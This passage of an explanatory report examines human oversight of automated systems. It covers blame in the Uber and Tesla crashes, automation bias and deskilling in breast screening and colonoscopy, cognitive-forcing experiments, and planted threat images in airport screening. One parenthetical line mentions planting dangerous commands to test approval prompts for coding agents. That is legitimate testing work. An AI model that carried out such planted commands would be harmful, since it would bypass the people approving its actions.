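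Uber trained its drivers with motorised dummies that stepped into the road away from crosswalks, and drivers told investigators that they often met pedestrians who did the same. The company had foreseen the situation and was relying on the driver to handle what the software could not. It had no dedicated safety manager to ask whether one unsupervised person could do that reliably. The head of operations was also responsible for safety, but had no experience in safety management.

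### Three official answers

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

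Of the Board's 19 findings, 11 concern Uber or its system, although someone who read only the probable cause would blame the driver. The Board also called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so Uber should have planned for it. In a separate statement, the Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, refused to call the crash an accident because it had been "predictable and avoidable". None of this settles who was liable, because the NTSB, like the BEA, does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of evidence in civil suits for damages.

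Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so the case went to Yavapai County for a decision on criminal charges. In a March 2019 letter, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted, gave no further explanation. According to Smart Cities Dive, she wanted the police to gather more evidence about Vasquez, including an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The NTSB adopted its findings about Uber's oversight eight months after her letter.

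Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. The television station KTNV reported that the charge carried at least a year in prison. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, LAist reported. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal.

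The sentence was light compared with the original charge. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing in the state. Because of the settlement, no civil jury decided how much of the fault was Uber's. The prosecutor who cleared the company did not explain the decision.

### Was the driver a moral crumple zone?

Madeleine Elish calls a person a "moral crumple zone" when others assign them responsibility that belongs elsewhere, for the behaviour of a system they had only limited control over. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame similarly protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include Air France 447.

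Vasquez's case fits Elish's description. She had no say in the one-person rule, the one-second pause or the decision to switch off Volvo's brakes. Uber made her the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency, as the NTSB put it, but alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact. Several people at Uber had made decisions that contributed to the death, but only she faced criminal charges.

Vasquez's control over the car fits less well. She could take over at any moment by braking or steering. Nothing about the car was confusing her, and she only had to look up, whereas the Air France co-pilots were trying to fly the aircraft while the instruments misled them. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation, but her duty was to watch the road, and a driver who was watching would not have needed to respond instantly.

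The case against her is therefore strong. Uber had trained her for three weeks, told her phones were forbidden and taught her to expect people crossing where they should not. She had completed the route in autonomous mode 73 times. She started streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Attention does fade during dull work, as Bainbridge argued, but she began breaking the phone rule before that evening's drive could have bored her.

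Landsberg thought the 73 uneventful trips explained why Vasquez started the show, because she had grown complacent over months and come to believe from experience that the car could drive without her. That is plausible, and it is a good reason to blame Uber for relying on a lone driver whom nobody checked, but a weaker reason to excuse Vasquez. Someone who finds it hard to stay alert can still choose not to play a television show. Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame (that she could have acted otherwise, could foresee the danger and fell short of a duty) also all seem to hold for her.

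They seem to hold for Uber's managers too. Elish's term is a better description of how the criminal law distributed the consequences than of what Vasquez did. She deserved some of the blame, but the decision to prosecute nobody else needs justifying.

### Why the responsibility gap fits badly

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can predict its behaviour. A machine that learns from experience may act on rules that no programmer wrote and that its operator cannot inspect or foresee. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator then has enough control to be responsible for the harm it causes. Matthias called this a responsibility gap. In his view, society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will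 be responsible for some of the harm they do.

One part of the Tempe crash resembles his description. Probably nobody at Uber could have predicted that the system would classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and then as a vehicle again. But Uber could expect an experimental system to make classification errors, and its engineers had decided how the software would handle them. They designed it to discard an object's past positions when its class changed. They also chose not to have it treat pedestrians away from a crosswalk as trying to cross the road. After the crash they changed both rules, and in Uber's own simulation the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

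The staffing, the unwatched recordings and the disabled brakes had nothing to do with machine learning. The NTSB did not name the managers responsible, but someone at Uber made each decision, and the company could presumably have identified them. People can usually be blamed for a crash even if, like these managers, they could not have known when or where it would happen. A manager who sends out a lorry with worn brakes is responsible for the resulting crash, wherever it happens. The hard part in Tempe was dividing responsibility among several people, and prosecuting one driver was a poor way to do it.

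### A jury divides the fault

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a civil jury in Miami divided the blame between the driver and Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

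In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, 67% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which is 33% of a total of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the amount Tesla owed to about $243 million. Carscoops described the verdict as the first by a federal jury on a fatal Autopilot crash.

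The jury thus held the driver mostly responsible but still made Tesla pay heavy damages. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, it found that Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had contributed to drivers' inattention. This reasoning resembles the NTSB's criticism of Uber, although McGee was a customer and Vasquez was an employee whose only job was to supervise the car. Her duty to watch was therefore clearer than his, but Uber also had far more control over how she worked than Tesla had over McGee.

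The verdict may still be overturned. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). In September 2026, Angulo and the Benavides estate replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

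Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) support Tesla, arguing that the verdict would require car makers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the judgment. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Applied to Tesla's share of that award, the limit would reduce punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal is still pending.

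## How AI changes doctors' judgement in breast screening and colonoscopy

Rafaela Vasquez and George McGee were looking away from the road when their cars hit someone. A radiologist who reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with an AI system's advice looks directly at the evidence and has trained for years to interpret it, so she should be better able to notice a mistake. Researchers can measure whether she does by planting wrong answers and seeing who follows them, or by counting how many growths a doctor finds when the AI system is off.

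### Wrong ratings on mammograms

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. With each image they saw a category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the product was simulated. The researchers made its suggestions correct for the first 10 mammograms, so that the radiologists would come to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

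| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to readers' accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right. On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers rated two or three correctly on average, and very experienced readers five or six. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases its AI system got right would learn almost nothing about which of them could read mammograms well without it.

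Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how the radiologists would have rated the same images alone. They would have got some of the 12 wrong anyway, and the correct suggestions may have raised their scores on the rest. In a smaller experiment from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries), once with AI marks and once without. Some of the marks pointed to aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers called those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

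The very experienced readers resisted false marks completely in one experiment but followed wrong categories about half the time in the other. This difference may be due to chance, because the aneurysm study had so few readers. Another possible reason is that a mark points to a particular spot, which an expert can inspect and dismiss, while a category assesses the whole image.

Dratsch's percentages are not error rates for a working clinic, because three in ten of the AI's later suggestions were wrong and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that inaccurate. A better product would mislead doctors less often, but they would also have less reason to expect a mistake.

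AI advice can also affect a doctor without changing her answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiologists in training reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI system's output and explained any changes. When they changed a mammogram's BI-RADS category, their reasons were fairly evenly mixed. Sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. The researchers suggest that this may be passive reassurance, in which the doctor feels more confident without looking at the image again. Such a doctor is presumably less likely to ask a colleague.

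### Flawed advice from a language model

A language model can produce a fluent argument for its diagnosis even when the diagnosis is wrong. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2025 to test the effect on doctors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. Under the registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which group a doctor was in. The doctors given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

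About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The rest could not be misled by it, so the average difference between the groups probably understates the effect on those who used it. The course clearly did not fully protect the doctors from being misled. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A doctor may make the same mistake after reading the error in a textbook or hearing it from a senior colleague. The trial cannot rule this out, because both groups got their advice from ChatGPT and only its accuracy differed. Testing it would have required another group of doctors who received the same errors under a colleague's name. Dratsch's experiment has the same limitation, since nobody told any of the radiologists that a wrong category came from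 another radiologist.

The objection is right about what these experiments prove, but it should not reassure a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool, because the patient gets the wrong diagnosis either way. It does affect the choice of remedy. If doctors defer specifically to machines, teaching them how machines fail should help. If they would follow any confident suggestion, the hospital would do better to have them settle on a diagnosis before they see the tool's suggestion.

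### Colonoscopy on the days without AI

Dratsch and Qazi measured the immediate effect of bad advice. Even good advice might deskill doctors over months of use, as cockpit automation seems to have deskilled pilots.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the lining of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. She looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, so that she can remove them. Detection software marks suspicious spots on her screen as she looks. The usual measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

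Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres installed detection software in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. This let the researchers compare the doctors' work on days without AI with their work in the three months before installation. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

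| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063), but they are so uncommon that a study of this size could easily miss a modest fall.

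### Why the Polish study cannot settle the cause

A comparison of the same doctors before and after a change measures

observed change = effect of the AI + effect of everything else that changed.

All four centres installed the software within three weeks of one another, so the researchers had no comparison group. Results from centres without the software over the same months would have let them estimate the second term and subtract it.

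Much else changed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may find fewer adenomas, and patients from a waiting list may have fewer to find. The researchers could not fully adjust for differences between patients, because they did not know why more than a third had come for a colonoscopy. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

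Detection rates fell the most at the two centres where they had been highest beforehand, including a drop of 12 percentage points from 39.7% at one of them. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually high rate for a few months, partly by luck, will tend to have a lower rate in the next few, regardless of the software it uses.

The results with AI on are also puzzling. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the Polish doctors had lost none of their ability and their patients had been similar, their detection rate with AI should have risen well above 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the software was partly making up for a decline it had caused. They add that the same decline may have made AI look more effective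 in earlier trials, by weakening the doctors in the comparison groups. But the rates with and without AI would also both have dropped if the winter's patients had fewer adenomas. The study's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The speed of the fall is another reason for caution. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, questioned in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. He thought they might only have changed their habits. An eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite makes this plausible, because endoscopists moved their eyes less when the AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marks may keep searching less widely when it is off.

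van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, they argue, doctors practise that part less and attend to others, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and called for trials to find out whether the effect is genuine.

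### What the 2026 studies found

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. (A polyp is any growth on the lining, and adenomas are one kind.)

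The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had AI, in 39.5% with it, and in 36.3% after the researchers took it away. Adjusted for differences between the patients, the first and last figures were practically the same. The rates for the six experienced doctors were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, so AI did not noticeably help them or leave them worse off.

The Norwegian and Polish results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit Osmani's idea of a changed habit better than a lost skill. It would not help a hospital that plans to keep its AI system, because its doctors, like the Polish ones, would still be using AI regularly. If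 the system suddenly failed, they would have to work unaided with the habits they had formed while using it.

The Norwegian trial had no comparison group either. Its less experienced doctors did their last phase about 17 months after their first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. If polyp detection and adenoma detection are comparable measures, this interval rules out a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one.

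A Japanese study challenges the Polish result more directly, because its doctors kept using AI. Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve in their procedures without AI, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, so this study could also have missed a loss of skill caused by AI.

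The US Veterans Health Administration has shown that a large study with comparison sites is feasible. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the agency gave 42 randomly selected facilities the same device that the Norwegian doctors used and compared them with 97 others. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, AI raised detection for doctors at every skill level, whereas the Norwegian trial had not found an increase for its six experienced doctors. A similar comparison of procedures done without AI would show whether the Polish fall was real. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent and adds that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy prevents cancers or deaths.

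### How MASAI divided the reading

The evidence in favour of AI is much stronger in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), AI software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists still decided which women to call back for more tests.

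Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the numbers of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

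| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (82 cancers) | 1.76 (93 cancers) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Interval cancers are often aggressive, and radiologists missed some of them at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers for every 1.55 interval cancers, a sensitivity of about 80%. The extra detection did not come from calling back more healthy women, which would have lowered specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared.

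The radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. If standard screening means two readings per woman, the AI arrangement needed about 1.1, so most women's mammograms had a single reader.

News reports such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction to a moderate increase. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly passed that test. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), but the researchers report this only descriptively.

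With AI, radiologists also found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers, those diagnosed in the two years after screening, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. The European panel leans towards the view that finding them is beneficial, because most were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes.

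MASAI measured how well radiologists and the software performed together. Its published results do not show whether the radiologists would now read worse without it, a question the Polish study examined for endoscopists. AJMC (2026) quotes Gommers as saying that AI could relieve radiologists and free them for other clinical tasks. A 44% reduction in reading also gives each radiologist less practice, unless the hospital assigns fewer radiologists to read.

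### What preserved judgement and what weakened it

The MASAI trial kept a second radiologist for the women most likely to have cancer, so a colleague could still disagree if the first reader trusted the software too much or too little. The arrangement is weakest when the software gives a low score to a woman who has cancer. Only one radiologist reads her mammogram, and a radiologist who knows the sorting rule also knows that the software rated her risk as low. The trial's results suggest that better detection in other women at least made up for such cases.

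The radiologists in Dratsch's study worked without a second reader, and they saw the suggested category with the image, before choosing their own. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists instead read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its score passed a set threshold, the examination went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. A wrong score could still sway that discussion, but it could not affect the radiologists' initial readings. However, using AI this way does not reduce the amount of reading radiologists have to do.

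Endoscopists cannot easily finish their own search before seeing what the AI has marked. The software marks the screen while they are still searching, so it can change where they look as well as what they conclude. An endoscopist who waits for a mark may also take its absence as a sign that the bowel is clear. To search independently, she would have to inspect the bowel first without the AI and then again with it on.

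Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence, told the Science Media Centre that an expert who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing may feel safer. This would give doctors a reason to defer to AI that they do not have with a textbook. It depends on how the hospital treats mistakes, since investigating every wrong override but no wrong agreement encourages doctors to agree.

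Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule regular practice with the AI off to preserve doctors' unaided skill, and to audit performance with and without it separately. The audit would reveal any decline like the Polish one before the software failed. But practising without AI on patients risks missing polyps. The less experienced Norwegian doctors, who most need the practice, found a sizeable polyp in about eight more of every 100 colonoscopies while using AI than before they had it. The letter also allows for practice on simulators, which would avoid this risk, but it gives no evidence that this would keep up a doctor's detection rate in real colonoscopies.

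## Experiments on making reviewers think before they accept

Cognitive forcing adds a step at the moment of decision that makes people reason for themselves, such as having doctors settle on a diagnosis before they see the AI system's suggestion. Doctors already used such steps without AI, including checklists, pauses before committing to a diagnosis, and instructions to rule out an alternative.

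An AI system can explain its suggestions to help people spot bad reasoning, but Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argued in *To Trust or to Think* that reading every explanation critically takes too much effort. Most people instead form a general impression of how good the system is, and an explanation can improve that impression even if nobody checks it.

### Taking the carbohydrates off a plate

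To test whether forcing people to think works better, Buçinca and colleagues analysed the answers of 199 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour.

A simulated AI system helped them. It identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals. In the rest it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates. Each participant worked with two of the available designs, and the AI was wrong on three of the 12 scored meals in each. One design had no AI. Two simple designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also gave a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. The other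 three designs used cognitive forcing:

- In "on demand", participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- In "wait", they saw it after 30 seconds.
- In "update", they made their own choice first and could then revise it.

| Average result | No AI | Simple designs | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | does not apply | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
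| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

People who were pushed to think before accepting the AI's suggestion were less likely to follow it when it chose the wrong ingredient to replace, but they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. For the full decision of what to replace and what to use instead, the share who followed the AI's mistake fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

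Forcing also did not improve accuracy over all the meals. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the simple designs and 67% with forcing. This is a rough calculation and the difference may be noise, but if real, it would explain the result. People who are more willing to reject bad advice may also reject some good advice, and the AI gave good advice three times as often as bad.

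When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, though the average ratings were fairly close. Asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, people gave the forcing designs 3.62, the simple designs 3.78 and working without AI 3.13. The difference between the forcing and simple designs was not statistically significant. A deployer that introduces forcing should expect some complaints, but these ratings do not suggest widespread resistance.

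Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong about a meal, these people made the best full decision 2% of the time with the simple designs and 11% with forcing. For everyone else the figures were 3% and 6%, a difference that could again be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient, so the evidence for the warning comes from the harder half of the task.

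The experiment found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so it gives no reason to think that making people decide first works better than making them wait half a minute.

### An AI system that gets worse at hearing murmurs

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested deciding first with medically trained people and an AI system that deteriorated while they used it. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 residents and 11 more experienced doctors.

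Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The others listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence before they saw the verdict, and could then change their answer. Everyone had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had scripted its verdicts so that it made more mistakes with each block of ten recordings. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was broken.

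| Block | AI's accuracy | AI's errors | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | Better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | Better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58% |

Random guessing would get about half the recordings right, so 58% is a poor score. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

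The two groups were about equally accurate over the whole experiment. In the last block, participants who decided first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's verdict first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The gap is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, because scores varied widely within each group of 24. A rough calculation from the reported spread puts the gap at about 1.75 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. However, the difference between the groups' patterns across all four blocks was statistically significant.

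In the group that decided first, the accuracy of participants' first answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. They lost accuracy after seeing the AI's verdict, when they replaced correct answers with its wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI.

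Some arithmetic shows why this was a natural mistake. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI really is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.224,

or about 22% of recordings. The AI is right in 0.192 of that 0.224, which is 86% of the disagreements. A doctor who believes the advertised figure should therefore usually give way, and deciding first does not change that. It shows her that she and the AI disagree, but not who is right.

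The doctor could, however, have noticed how often she disagreed with the AI. In the last block the AI was wrong every time, so a doctor who was still right 80% of the time would have disagreed with it on 80% of recordings instead of 22%. A computer could count the disagreements for her, since few people keep count while trying to hear a murmur.

### What could reconcile the two results

Cognitive forcing did not raise overall accuracy in any of the experiments. The results differ on whether it protects people when the AI is wrong, and the most likely explanation is that mistakes about a meal are easier to check than mistakes about a heart sound. If the AI overlooks the rice, someone who has looked at the plate can notice the mistake, but a doctor who replays an ambiguous heart sound hears the same noise. The participants in the heart-sound trial also rated their own skill at listening to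 hearts at 3 out of 5 on average, so many had little reason to overrule a system they believed was 96% accurate.

The studies also compared different things. Buçinca and colleagues pooled three kinds of forcing, and only one of them had people decide first. Their simple designs came with explanations, whereas the heart-sound AI gave only a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal". Explanations may make seeing the AI's answer first more harmful. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first. If explanations do add to the harm, deciding first should help the insurance clerk with a fluent summary more than it helped doctors with a one-word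 verdict, but nobody has tested that directly.

Recording an unaided answer also lets the organisation compare it with the AI's answer, a use that neither experiment tested. The organisation can then investigate if disagreements become more common, even if the reviewer always ends up accepting the AI's answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that hospitals monitor disagreement between clinicians and AI and record why clinicians accept or reject advice. Schlicker and colleagues add that making an assessment before seeing the AI's may help preserve diagnostic skill, but takes more time.

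### Planted threats in airport baggage

A rise in disagreements tells a hospital that something has changed, but it does not show whether the doctors or the AI are at fault. To find that out, someone needs cases with known answers. Airports have many years of experience with creating such cases. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing baggage scanners that showed staff false images of guns and other threats. The technique is called threat image projection. (Anthropic has similarly planted dangerous commands in a test of approval prompts for coding agents.)

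The system inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the image again with the item removed. If not, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. The system records whether the screener catches or misses each planted item.

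Airports hope that this will improve detection because people tend to miss things they rarely encounter. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when about 2% of images contained one than when half did. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects in each image and decided sooner that nothing was there. They also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that they were less willing to report a threat.

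If the same holds for insurance claims, planted errors should make the clerk catch more mistakes but also overturn more correct answers. A false alarm at an airport usually leads to a bag search, but a wrongly overturned claim may deprive a customer of her payment. The laboratory results also provide little evidence about planting at a realistic rate. Airports typically plant threats in 1% to 4% of bags, which is still close to the low end of the range used in the experiments.

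There is better evidence that planted threats measure performance. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' detection of these images with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past them. Screeners who caught more planted images were also more likely to catch the real items. An earlier study had found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another. Every screener at the airport saw planted images, so the results cannot show whether the images improved their performance.

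Buser and colleagues also worked out how many planted images a fair score needs. They define reliability as the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them, with the remainder due to luck. About 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than one in ten. If a test has reliability r₁, one that is k times as long has reliability

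r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁).

The researchers recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.9 takes about 390 planted images, according to the formula.

If an insurer planted errors in 2.9% of claims, the rate at this airport, and the airport's results held for claims, a clerk would have to review about 3,400 claims before her score reached a reliability of 0.7. At forty seconds a claim, that is about 38 hours of work. A score reliable enough to justify disciplining her would take about 150 hours. Planted errors are more practical for assessing a whole team, because the insurer can combine everyone's results.

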